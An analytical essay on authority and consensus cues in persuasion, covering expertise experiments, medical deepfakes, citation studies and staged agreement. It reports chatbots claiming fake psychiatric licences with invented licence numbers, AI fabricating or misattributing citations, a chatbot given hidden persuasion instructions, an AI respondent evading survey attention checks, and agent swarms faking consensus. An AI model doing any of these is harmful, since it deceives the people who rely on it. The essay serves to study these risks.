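*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) reports a classic experiment on expert sources. Students at the University of Missouri heard a recording that argued for requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam. Some believed the university might introduce the exam the following year, and others believed it might do so in ten years. The experimenters used either strong or weak arguments, and attributed them either to the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, a respected national body, or to a class at a local high school.

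Students who might have to sit the examination responded mainly to the arguments, while those who would have left long before it was introduced responded mainly to the source. The later Maryland experiments reversed this pattern for expertise by making the credentials on Mr Whittaker's résumé long enough to take effort to read.

The experimenters, not the Carnegie Commission, wrote the argument that the students heard. Experimenters usually write the messages in laboratory studies of expertise, so much of the classic evidence on authority is already about fabricated cues. It shows that these cues can persuade people who have no reason to suspect them.

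Wilson and Sherrell (1993) pooled research of this kind in a meta-analysis, *Source Effects in Communication and Persuasion Research*. Differences in expertise explained about 16 percent of the variation in persuasion, compared with an average of 9 percent for all the source features they examined. Sixteen percent corresponds to a correlation of 0.4, which is large for this field. But the averages came from studies that had found statistically significant effects, so they probably overstate what a credential usually adds.

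### Borrowed and invented experts

A seller can fake a doctor's endorsement by impersonating a real doctor or inventing one. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, call the resulting credibility "synthetic authority". Impersonation exploits trust that a clinician has already earned, while a seller who invents a doctor has to build that trust with a title, a white coat and clinical language.

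Impersonation often relies on deepfakes, which are recordings made or altered with AI to show people saying or doing things they never did. eWeek's *AI Deepfakes of Real Doctors Flood Social Media With Health Misinformation* (December 2025) reported that the fact-checking organisation Full Fact had found hundreds of videos on TikTok and other platforms that used altered images and voices of real doctors to sell supplements and spread false health claims. Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026) reported that fake advertisements for an Alzheimer's cure used the likeness of Sanjay Gupta, a neurosurgeon and television medical correspondent.

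People often fail to recognise such a fake by ear. Malkoç's framework for studying health misinformation, *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, cites an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners judged a cloned voice and the original to be the same person about 80 percent of the time, but correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time. Malkoç uses the term "embodied authority transfer" for using a real physician's face and voice to support claims the physician never made, and suggests that a familiar face produces trust before the viewer has considered the claim. That is plausible, but Baydili and colleagues note that many of the framework's relationships still need direct tests.

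Looking up the doctor would reveal that Dr Malloway does not exist, but a viewer who looked up Gupta after seeing the deepfake would find a real physician with real qualifications and might trust the advertisement more. To detect the fraud, the viewer has to find out whether Gupta made that particular recommendation. Even then, as Baydili and colleagues point out, proving the impersonation does not prove that the medical claim is false.

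People use physician deepfakes for more than endorsing products. *Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (Athni, 2026), as summarised in *That Medical Supplement Ad May Be A Deepfake AI Doctor* (Campbell, 2026), also identifies disinformation, engagement farming (posting material to collect clicks and followers) and phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or other private data).

Invented doctors have also found large audiences. *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, identified 232 Facebook accounts that posted supposed health advice in English or Spanish. Together they had more than 81.5 million followers, and 36.2 percent of the accounts published videos with AI-generated characters posing as doctors. In 37 cases, the profile itself posed as a doctor.

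One of these profiles, "Dr Alejandro Gómez", said in a video that four fruits starve cancer cells, which no evidence supports. The journalists found no sign that the doctor existed, and the video carried a digital watermark from Google's AI tools. It asked viewers to comment "NATURAL" to receive an e-book. Many did, and one wrote, "Thank you for your advice, doctor." Other accounts linked to supplements, including one on Amazon for €29.59. Some fakes were careless, such as an account named "Dra Barbara" whose profile picture read "Dr K. Smith".

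The total of 81.5 million followers covers all 232 accounts, including those that posed as grandparents or healers, and may count the same person more than once. The Gómez video had about 19,000 views. Investigations like these prove that the practice exists and that some viewers believe the doctor is real, but they do not measure how common the practice is or how many people change their minds.

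### Chatbots that claim a licence

A chatbot can claim credentials during a conversation, in answer to a user's question. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose platform Character.AI lets users create AI characters and talk to them. According to Fortune (2026), a state investigator searched the platform for "psychiatry" and found many characters, including one described as a doctor of psychiatry.

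Athni's *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* describes the complaint, which alleges that a character named "Emilie" claimed to be a psychiatrist trained at Imperial College London and licensed in Pennsylvania and the United Kingdom. The character allegedly gave a made-up Pennsylvania licence number and said it could assess whether medication might help a depressed patient.

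Chatbots on other platforms did much the same. Spotlight PA (2026), a Pennsylvania news organisation, tested ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots by choosing or creating a doctor character, describing symptoms and asking for a diagnosis. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when prompted, according to the report as carried by Insurance Journal (2026). ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

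The reporter had chosen or requested a doctor, so the test shows what a chatbot does when a role calls for credentials, but it doesn't measure how often chatbots claim credentials unprompted. Still, the difference between services suggests that they can prevent chatbots from claiming false licences. Someone who picks a ready-made psychiatrist from a menu may also not know that another user wrote the character.

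A licence number is a more deceptive cue than "leading doctors" because it seems easy to check. Licence numbers normally match an entry in an official register, and a patient may assume that nobody would risk giving a false one. That assumption is somewhat reasonable for human impostors, who could be prosecuted. A language model can produce a number in the right format without that risk, so the number is much weaker evidence until someone looks it up.

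Some services use a doctor's title as an authority cue while denying that they practise medicine. Athni describes Doctronic, a system that Utah adopted in January 2026 to automate routine prescription renewals. Its marketing calls it an AI doctor, but its disclaimers, which users may not notice, state that it is unlicensed and does not give medical advice. Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the programme, arguing that even a refill requires clinical judgement.

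### Experiments that vary the expert

In their October 2026 review, Baydili and colleagues find few studies that directly test how synthetic clinicians influence audiences. They call for experiments that present the same false claim through a real clinician, an unknown person, an obvious avatar and an unauthorised deepfake. The experiments described earlier, on authority advertisements and restaurant posts, do not fill this gap because neither isolated the authority cue.

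An experiment by Xie and Li gave 120 people AI-generated health news and varied the source, the emotional tone and the medium. Participants found misleading news harder to spot when it came from an authoritative source than when the source had little authority. The size of the effect is uncertain because the participants were spread over several conditions. The study also asked people to spot misleading news, which probably made them more suspicious than someone scrolling through a feed.

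In a study of 543 participants, Xu and colleagues found that corrections of misinformation changed beliefs more when attributed to a government health authority than when attributed to a chatbot or to no particular source. The perceived credibility of the source statistically mediated this difference. This is good evidence that a source label can change beliefs, although here the label helped correct false beliefs rather than create them.

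Putting a false claim in a deepfake video does not clearly make it more persuasive. Lee and Hameleers compared a deepfake about cancer prevention with false text. When the analysis adjusted for the false beliefs people started with, those who saw the deepfake held more false beliefs afterwards. Without that adjustment, the difference was not statistically significant. The two groups were about equally likely to say they would verify the information.

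Authority can mislead language models too. Omar and colleagues sent more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical claims to 20 models. The models accepted the claims in 31.7 percent of responses when the wording was neutral and 34.6 percent when it appealed to authority. Format had a much larger effect. Models accepted false recommendations far more often in what looked like a clinical record than in a social media post. Clinical records are normally more reliable than social media posts, so giving them more weight is sensible unless someone has inserted a false claim.

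### Citations as authority cues

A citation indicates that another source supports a claim, and it may let readers check that claim. Readers who follow the link and read the page are weighing evidence, while those who see "[1]" after a sentence and move on are using the citation as an authority cue. Readers who don't check can be misled, because the cited page may not support the claim or even exist.

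Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested citations as a cue in March 2024. They invited 303 people to ask ten questions each on any subject. ChatGPT, running GPT-4, wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to at most three sentences. Participants saw no citations, one or five. The researchers found relevant citations by searching the web for pages that matched the answer, and took random ones from other participants' questions, so an answer about tax might link to a page about volcanoes. They added the citations after ChatGPT had written the answer, so the text did not depend on them, which makes this a fairly clean test of the cue.

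On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated their trust in answers without citations at 7.73 on average. One citation raised the average to 8.10, and five raised it to 8.17. Both were significantly higher than with no citation but did not differ significantly from each other. Most of the gain seems to have come from having any citation at all, which suggests that people did not count each source as separate evidence.

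Citations raised trust less when they were random. In an analysis that adjusted for participants' age, education and other characteristics, citations added 0.39 points of trust, but random ones added 0.27 less, which would leave them only about 0.13 points better than no citations. According to the abstract, trust increased even when citations were random, but the published results don't include a test of that 0.13-point difference. In the closest comparison, answers with random citations that people checked averaged 7.55, slightly below answers with no citation, and the difference was not significant.

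The penalty for random citations is hard to explain. Relevant and random citations looked identical until a participant moved the mouse over the citation number and saw the web address. People did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8 percent. If the penalty came only from those answers, it would have to average nearly 3 points among them to produce the overall average of 0.27. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, so checked answers with relevant citations would have to average more than 10, the top of the scale. People also didn't trust later answers less after checking a random citation. Much of the penalty may therefore reflect chance differences between the people in the two groups.

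The margin of error for the main result is wider than reported. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, although some people rate everything highly, and each group had only about a hundred people. The experiment also measured trust in an answer rather than belief in its content.

Ding and colleagues found that people who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. They take this as support for the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone involves a willingness not to monitor them. But doubtful readers are more likely to check, so checking may not be what lowered trust. More people checked at least once when given five citations (59 of 101) than when given one (24 of 96), though five citations also gave them more to check.

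### What users reward

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined citations on a much larger scale, using AI systems that search the web before answering. Between March and May 2025, people from 136 countries asked their own questions on a public website. Two anonymous systems answered each question, and the user could vote for the better answer. The resulting dataset contains over 24,000 conversations and about 12,000 votes.

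They analysed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from paired contests. Adding a feature such as the number of citations gives

odds of preferring A to B = exp(difference in system strength + coefficient × difference in the feature)

where the researchers first put the difference in the feature on a standard scale. The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209. Between equally strong systems, a lead of one unit on that scale gives odds of about 1.23 to 1, so the answer with more citations would win about 55 percent of the time.

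Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to compare the claims in about 800 conversations with the pages cited for them. Irrelevant citations had almost the same coefficient (0.27) as citations that supported the claim (0.29). Between otherwise equal systems, these coefficients correspond to winning about 56.7 and 57.2 percent of the time. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

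The irrelevant citations often led to a page on a related topic, or to one that did not quite state what the answer inferred from it. A reader would usually have to open and read the page to notice the problem, whereas the web address alone was enough to identify some of the random links in the experiment by Ding and colleagues as irrelevant.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that these results are correlations. Users also preferred longer answers (coefficient 0.334), which have more room for citations. Answers with many citations may also be better researched, so quality might explain why users preferred them. Quality is a less convincing explanation for why irrelevant citations did nearly as well as supporting ones, unless systems that cite widely also write better answers.

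Users tended to prefer answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and to disfavour those citing Wikipedia, so they did not simply favour the most established sources. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that encyclopedia articles are often too broad for a specific question or too slow for recent news. If so, users were judging relevance sensibly, and people may notice what kind of source an answer cites even if they do not check whether it supports the claim.

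Miroyan and colleagues propose using votes like these to train models that predict human preferences. Developers could then use those models to improve their systems. Unless developers also measure whether citations support the claims, this would reward a system for adding sources that merely look relevant.

AI models can also invent citations or get their details wrong. Baydili and colleagues report an audit by Linardon and colleagues, who had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health topics. Of its 176 citations, 35 referred to publications that did not exist, and 64 of the 141 real ones contained errors in details such as a title or date. The other 77, or 44 percent of the total, were real and correctly described, though some of them may not have supported the text. GPT-4o is now old, and systems that search the web can copy references from real pages, so the figure does not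 describe current products. The Search Arena results suggest that with web search the more common problem may be a real source that does not support the claim, which is harder to spot than one that does not exist.

### The AI itself as an authority

A chatbot's answer may persuade people even when it mentions no doctor and cites no source, because they regard the AI itself as knowledgeable. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking its output. Baydili and colleagues describe a scenario study by Gu and colleagues with 594 participants. People who credited AI with more diagnostic ability felt less uncertain about its information and were less inclined to try to tell whether it was misinformation. The study measured intentions, so it cannot show how often people actually skip this check.

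In a survey in four European countries, people with higher AI literacy tended to trust AI-generated health information more, while health literacy was not significantly associated with trust. The greater trust could be reasonable if people who understand AI know better what it does well. It could also be that people who like AI both learn more about it and trust it more.

Other studies find that people give less weight to AI. Sun and colleagues found that readers trusted health information written by a language model more than information written by people, but trusted information labelled as AI-written less than information labelled as human-written. These findings are compatible because the first concerns the quality of the text and the second the reputation of its supposed author. Ballot and colleagues had 554 people discuss COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. The conversations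 reduced belief in the theories, and did so more when participants thought they were talking to a person.

In political disputes, AI may have an advantage. Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek. Participants read a message that argued against their view on a policy issue. For example, someone in favour of vaccination read a case against it. Everyone on the same side of an issue read the same message, prepared by the researchers, but some were told that people had written it and others that AI had.

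In the first two experiments, people were more receptive to the opposing message when they thought it came from AI. In the third, they were more willing to share the arguments and look for further information. In the fourth, they felt less hostility towards the other side. Tormala attributes the difference to people's beliefs that AI has no wish to persuade, is not inherently biased and has access to a great deal of information. These outcomes concern openness, which may or may not lead people to change their minds.

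The source AI was compared with probably explains much of the conflict between these studies. When people read a political argument against their own view, they may assume that a human author is biased and trying to win, which makes AI look good by comparison. Xu and colleagues compared a chatbot with a government health authority, which had more credibility. Whether people defer to AI or discount it may therefore depend more on the comparison source than on a fixed attitude to machines. The studies also differ in topic and in what they measured, so testing this explanation requires an experiment that varies the comparison source.

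Whether people should defer to a language model is a separate question. On many subjects, a current model can answer more questions correctly than most of its users, and it can meet the definition of an epistemic authority for them. But it may sound just as confident on questions where it is less reliable. Shin and colleagues tested three language models on 2,000 simulated patient questions about radiology reports. The models were accurate on 98.1 percent of questions about terminology but only 82.3 percent of those about how confident a diagnosis was. Most of the 131 responses that contained clinically significant misinformation expressed high confidence. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but a confident tone helps a patient only if the model sounds less confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

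People also can't safely assume that a chatbot's answers aren't meant to persuade them. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini had hidden instructions to win people over to one side. A supplement seller could give its own chatbot similar instructions, and a customer who sees the chatbot as a neutral expert would have no reason to discount its praise of Velinoct as a sales pitch.

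## Consensus: claims of agreement and staged agreement

The consensus cue in the Velinoct advertisement is "Most users say they fall asleep faster." The weight it deserves depends on who makes up the majority and what they did or said, and a writer can describe very different majorities in almost the same words.

Psychologists call a statement about what most people do a descriptive norm, and a statement about what most people approve of an injunctive norm. The two can conflict. Most drivers on a motorway may break the speed limit even though most people disapprove of speeding. If most people with insomnia take magnesium, they may do so because it is cheap or because their friends take it, so its popularity doesn't show that it works.

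Agreement among experts is usually stronger evidence than agreement among the general public, because experts have studied the question. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, treat scientific consensus as a descriptive norm among experts. A claim of expert consensus is therefore both a consensus cue and an authority cue.

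Popularity figures such as star ratings, sales and follower numbers look more exact than "most users", but they also need interpretation. A star rating reflects only the buyers who chose to leave one. A poll in which 70 percent prefer one capsule to another does not show how strongly they prefer it, and nearly everyone may have found the two about equally good.

The Velinoct claim is based on what users say about their own sleep. People often buy a remedy during an unusually bad spell and would have slept better afterwards anyway, and those who notice no benefit stop being users. Most users of a useless capsule can therefore be satisfied with it. Suppose 90 percent of supplements that work have a satisfied majority, as do 60 percent of those that don't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so a reader who gave Velinoct a 20 percent chance of working should raise that estimate to only about 27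 percent, even if the majority is real.

### Two reasons to follow a majority

People may follow a majority because they treat its opinion as information (informational influence) or because they want its acceptance (normative influence). *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) uses these standard terms. For example, a diner who picks the busier of two unfamiliar restaurants is treating other people's choices as information, while one who orders wine because everyone else at the table did probably wants acceptance.

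In 1935 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed people a still point of light in a dark room, where it appears to move, and asked how far it had moved. Their estimates differed when they answered alone but converged when they answered in groups. When they later judged the light alone, they kept to the group's estimate even though they had no group to please. They seem to have treated the others' answers as evidence of how far the light had moved.

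In 1996, Baron, Vandello and Brunsman asked people to pick a suspect out of a line-up they had seen only briefly, after three of the experimenters' assistants had all given the same wrong answer. People repeated that answer 35 percent of the time when they thought the test was still under development, and 51 percent when they believed police and courts would use it. Caring more about being right made them follow the group more, presumably because they had hardly seen the faces and had little else to go on.

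A claimed majority probably influences a person reading an advertisement alone mainly as information, because nobody is there to disappoint. The desire for acceptance matters more in a comment thread or group chat, where others can reply to them. The social conformity pressure that Akbulut and colleagues counted in Gemini's replies also appeals to this desire.

### When experts really do agree

The most heavily tested consensus cue is the true claim that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Većkalov and colleagues put agreement in the scientific literature at 97 to 99.9 percent. The public tends to guess much lower. Average estimates in six European countries ranged from 65 percent in the United Kingdom to 71 percent in Ireland.

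A preregistered meta-analysis, *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised belief in the claim itself by only 0.12. The average person who saw the message would rank at about the 71st percentile of the control group for perceived agreement and the 55th for belief. Results were very similar for climate change and modified food, but there were too few vaccination experiments to support a conclusion.

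The larger number needs some caution, because someone who has just read "97 percent" can repeat the figure when asked how many scientists agree, without having changed their mind. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* addresses this objection and concludes that the messages do correct misperceptions. The smaller number is less open to the objection, because the message does not supply the answer in the same way.

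Većkalov and colleagues found much the same pattern among 10,527 people in 27 countries. The message improved estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations and beliefs about climate change by 0.06 to 0.10, but had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that 88 percent of surveyed authors from the UN's climate panel consider climate change a crisis brought no further benefit. Participants came from online convenience samples, 68 percent had a degree, and the national groups ranged from 9 people in Lebanon to 634 in Germany. The study is therefore good evidence that the effect is not limited to the United States, though its results for some individual countries are weak evidence.

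Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, found no overall evidence in 20 experiments with 19,200 participants that consensus messages backfire. In the 27-country test, the messages corrected estimates more among right-leaning people and those with less trust in climate scientists, whose estimates were further off to begin with.

The "gateway belief model" holds that seeing scientific agreement makes people more convinced and more worried, which leads them to support action. Tschötschel's *What is the Impact of Consensus Messages in Germany?* describes a 2025 meta-analysis of nine studies with 12,975 participants that supports this model. But seven of the studies came from the United States, and the effects in Germany were almost negligible, perhaps because most Germans were already convinced. *Strong correlational but no causal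 evidence* reports experiments in which consensus messages about vaccines raised perceived agreement by about 10 percentage points, but it found no causal evidence that this increased support for vaccination. People who already favour vaccines may simply be more inclined to believe that scientists agree.

These messages were true, but Tschötschel also reports a 2026 experiment by Göbel and colleagues that included a false one. They told some of their 943 German participants that 97 percent of scientists agree, told others that only 55 percent do, and gave the rest no figure. Everyone then watched an educational video. The false 55 percent figure lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement, but these recovered when the correct information followed soon after. People who saw the true figure also learned more from the video. The researchers suggest that the true figure made the scientists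 in the video seem more credible, so viewers may have engaged more deeply with what they said.

### Majorities cited by a chatbot

Appeals to a majority do not seem to be a strong tactic for chatbots, even though a chatbot can repeat them and adapt them to what the person says. *LLMs as Scalable Tools for Interactive Consumer Behavior Experiments* describes two studies in which a language model talked with participants and tried to change their consumer attitudes. In the first, about iPhones and Android phones, the model chose its own strategies, so cause and effect are as hard to separate as they were for the cues in Gemini's conversations.

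The second study avoided this problem by assigning the model a strategy. The conversations were about eating meat or shopping at Amazon or Walmart.com. Across the two studies, conversations changed people's stated attitudes and actual choices. Factual and informational appeals were particularly effective, while appeals to social consensus, which the researchers class as overtly manipulative, were less effective.

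They attribute the resistance to people noticing the attempt to persuade them. Perceived manipulation by the AI and openly expressed scepticism statistically accounted for much of the resistance, and people who already trusted AI were easier to persuade. This explanation makes sense for a conversation in which a chatbot keeps returning to what everyone else thinks. It may apply less to a single line in an advertisement, which a reader can absorb without feeling pushed. The study compared consensus appeals with facts, so it does not show that a consensus appeal is worse than saying nothing.

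People may also resist claims about what most people do when they can check those claims against daily life. In *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, 101 people had a short conversation with ChatGPT about eating meat. Afterwards they believed less strongly that eating meat is necessary and natural, but their belief that it is normal did not weaken. Most people have seen what their family and colleagues eat, so a chatbot cannot easily change their view of what is normal. The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from answering the questions twice.

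### Why copies should count for less

A message can also stage agreement, as theatres once did by hiring a claque, a group of people paid to start the applause. A seller can show the reader reviews from five satisfied users instead of reporting that most users are satisfied. A language model can write all five reviews in different styles, with different names and complaints about the packaging.

Five opinions are worth more than one only if they are at least partly independent. Take a reader who gives Velinoct a 20 percent chance of working, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose a genuine reviewer praises a supplement 60 percent of the time if it works and 30 percent of the time if it does not, so that each favourable review has a likelihood ratio of 2. Five independent favourable reviews multiply the odds by 2 five times:

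1/4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8

Odds of 8 to 1 are a probability of 89 percent. If four of the five reviews are copies of the first, they add no evidence, so the odds should double only once, to 1 to 2, or 33 percent. If the seller wrote all five, the praise would have appeared whether or not the capsule worked, so the reader's estimate should stay at 20 percent.

A reader usually does not know which of these happened. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that the seller wrote everything and a 90 percent chance that the five reviews are genuine and independent. The probability of five favourable reviews is then 0.9 × 0.6⁵ + 0.1, or about 17 percent, if the capsule works, and 0.9 × 0.3⁵ + 0.1, or about 10 percent, if it does not. The likelihood ratio falls from 32 to about 1.7.

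| Where the five favourable reviews came from | Chance that Velinoct works |
|---|---|
| Five independent users | 89% |
| One user, copied four times | 33% |
| Probably independent users, with a 10% chance that the seller wrote them all | 29% |
| The seller | 20% |

A small suspicion weakens the evidence so much because honest reviews are rarely unanimous. Even a capsule that works would get five favourable reviews out of five only about 8 percent of the time, whereas a dishonest seller can produce them every time. After seeing all five, this reader should think it about 86 percent likely that the seller wrote them. A mixture of praise and complaints would be less suspicious, but a seller can use a language model to write the complaints too.

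### Whether people notice copies

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether people make this adjustment. In their first experiment, 240 Americans read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four favourable articles, each quoting a different expert, and one unfavourable article. Another group read the same five articles, except that all four favourable ones quoted the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

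Quoting four experts raised agreement by 15 points compared with the third group, and quoting one expert four times raised it by 13. The 2-point difference was not statistically significant. When given a list of names, participants could usually pick out the ones they had read, so they had not overlooked the repetition.

These readers could reasonably have assumed that an economist consulted by four journalists might be especially good. Yousif and colleagues therefore replaced the articles with student essays on a Swedish tax policy, since students are in no position to vet an economist. The result hardly changed, even though every favourable essay also gave the same six facts, so that reading more essays provided no new information.

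| What people read about | Gain from separate sources | Gain from one repeated source |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| A Swedish tax policy, in student essays | 12 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, after first recalling the sources | 14 | 11 |
| Japan's economy, among people who had said separate sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
| A bear seen at a school | 23 | 4 |

The people in the fourth row had just stated the correct principle, but the repeated source still persuaded them. They may have discounted the copies somewhat, since the 6-point difference was not significant but the comparison included only about 80 people. People who had to recall the sources before giving their rating also showed signs of partly discounting the copies once the analysis excluded the most extreme answers, and a repeat of that experiment gave the same result.

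The clear exception was a claim that a bear had been seen on campus. When several reports all relied on the same student's account, people gave them little more weight than a single report. People can easily see that repeating one sighting doesn't add another. It is less obvious what a second expert adds to an economic forecast, and many claims about supplements and policies are more like forecasts than sightings.

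Readers did better in later experiments. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues point out that people in the earlier studies saw only three or four supporting sources, far fewer than they might see on social media. They showed participants mock posts from news accounts about genetically modified crops, starting with one on each side and then adding nine more on one side, three at a time. For one group each post cited a new expert, and for the other the posts kept citing the same one.

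Confidence rose about equally in both groups over the first four supporting posts. After that, it kept rising with new experts but levelled off with the repeated one. A second experiment with posts against the crops found the same pattern. The two analyses together included 278 people, all of whom had passed a memory check on the sources, so less attentive readers may do worse. Even the readers who passed gave the first few copies full weight, and further copies did not lower their confidence.

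Connor Desai and colleagues also review other replies to the original study. In one, people gave more weight to independent sources only when the experimenters strongly emphasised the independence. In another, only 23 percent of participants consistently preferred independent experts to a single repeated expert. People seem able to use independence as a clue, but many need help or a lot of repetition to do so.

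In all of these experiments, a repeated name was the clue that sources were not independent. A language model can remove that clue by inventing a new expert for every article. The four separate economists in the first experiment were fictional, and better reasoning about independence would not have protected readers, because everything on the page indicated that the sources were independent.

### Several AI voices in one conversation

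To measure how staged agreement among AI agents affects people, Song and colleagues had 94 participants discuss two social issues with one, three or five agents. The agents supported the participant's view on one issue and opposed it on the other. The content of the discussion was the same in all three groups, so the design comes close to isolating the effect of the number of agents.

People who talked with several agents moved further towards the agents' view when the agents disagreed with them, and became more extreme in their own view when the agents agreed with them. They also reported more social pressure, and some described wanting to belong to the group. But there is little reason to treat three agents as three sources. Song and colleagues note that anyone can set up several agents that draw on the same data, so the number of agents has no bearing on whether they are right.

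Five agents did not work better than three. More people in the five-agent group rejected the agents' arguments and moved away from the agents' position. They may have felt ganged up on by five agents who all agreed, which would fit the consumer experiments, where people resisted a chatbot that seemed to be manipulating them. But each group had only about 30 people, so the difference between three and five agents is uncertain, and so is the finding that younger participants were more easily influenced. The experiment also measured opinions only right after the conversation, so it doesn't show how long the changes lasted.

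### Reviews, public comments and surveys

Outside the laboratory, people often see other people's opinions as totals, which anyone who can add enough voices can change. Adding 60 invented five-star reviews to a product with 40 genuine reviews averaging 3.1 stars raises its average to 4.2, apparently from 100 customers. Sellers bought fake reviews long before language models existed. A model mainly makes them cheaper and more varied, and the variety gets them past readers and filters that look for repeated wording. Fluent text alone does not show how much the invented reviews increase sales.

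AI can misrepresent reviewers' opinions without inventing any reviews. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that summaries written by language models changed the sentiment of real reviews in 26.5 percent of cases. Customers were 32 percent more likely to buy a product after reading the summary than after reading the original review. Nobody had asked the models to promote the products, but readers still came away with too positive an impression of what the reviewers thought.

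Officials who invite public comments on a proposed rule are supposed to weigh arguments, not count votes, but the volume of comments can still suggest how the public feels. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, had a program write and submit 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. That was more than half of the 1,810 comments received. The program used GPT-2, a primitive model by current standards, but people who later tried to tell a sample of its comments from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss told the agency and withdrew the comments, so the case shows that the method works but not that it has changed a rule.

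Opinion surveys are a more serious target because journalists and politicians quote them as the best available measure of what most people think. A false majority in a poll reaches readers under a real polling company's name. PPC Land's *LLMs achieve 90% accuracy in replicating consumer purchase intent* describes an open attempt to simulate respondents. Researchers from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash play consumers in 57 surveys on personal care products, which 9,300 people had also answered. When asked directly for a number, the models gave unrealistic patterns of ratings. A method based on the meaning of their answers worked much better. Its results matched the human ones 90 percent as closely as people's answers match when they are surveyed twice.

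The companies did this openly to save money on research, but someone who wanted to corrupt a survey could use similar methods to produce believable answers. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks, which survey companies use to catch careless or automated answers. He also calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. So few would have been enough because the polls were close.

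### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best evidence from a real campaign comes from DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. The site had fake journalists and mixed invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, with routine news. One story falsely claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. Someone who heard the story from several of them could easily have mistaken it for several separate reports.

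Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared the site's output before and after it began using a language model on 20 September 2023. Until then the operators had copied articles from other outlets almost word for word, and afterwards they published rewritten versions. The researchers could date the change because some articles contained stray notes from the model, including one crediting GPT-3 and another saying the article took a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO. Other notes show that the model had scored articles for importance, presumably to help the operators choose which to use.

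After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its more active period beforehand. The researchers left out the two months just before the change, when the site had slowed down, so as not to exaggerate the increase. The range of topics also widened, with their measure of how many topics a typical article touched on rising from 0.29 to 0.45. News of the war in Gaza, which began within three weeks of the change, could have caused part of this, but coverage of guns and crime increased even after the analysis accounted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The researchers cannot rule out other changes at the site, such as new staff or a bigger budget.

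In a test of persuasiveness, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after it. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' main claims compared with a baseline. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but not significantly so, and people found the website equally credible in both periods.

The model therefore helped the operators produce more articles on more subjects without a detectable loss of quality, but it did not make individual articles more convincing. The comparison text, written by human propagandists and partisan journalists, was already persuasive, and GPT-3 was far weaker than current models. For staged agreement, the number of articles may matter more than how persuasive each one is, because a steady flow of ordinary news makes a fake outlet look like an independent source.

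### Swarms: what exists and what researchers expect

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a 2026 policy article in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect the next step to be swarms of AI agents that run thousands of invented personas. Older networks of automated accounts mostly repeated one script, and platforms caught them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. Agents in a swarm could each write in their own style, remember earlier conversations and post at irregular times. They could join different communities, test which messages get a response and share the results.

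The article describes an immediate danger of "synthetic consensus", in which many seemingly unrelated people appear to reach the same opinion within days. This would exploit both reasons for following a majority. The personas would look like independent sources of information, and those embedded in a community could also make dissent uncomfortable. Schroeder and colleagues connect this with the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the average of many judgements can be more accurate than individual experts. That effect depends on the judgements being independent, so adding a thousand personas run by one operator would not make the collective judgement any wiser.

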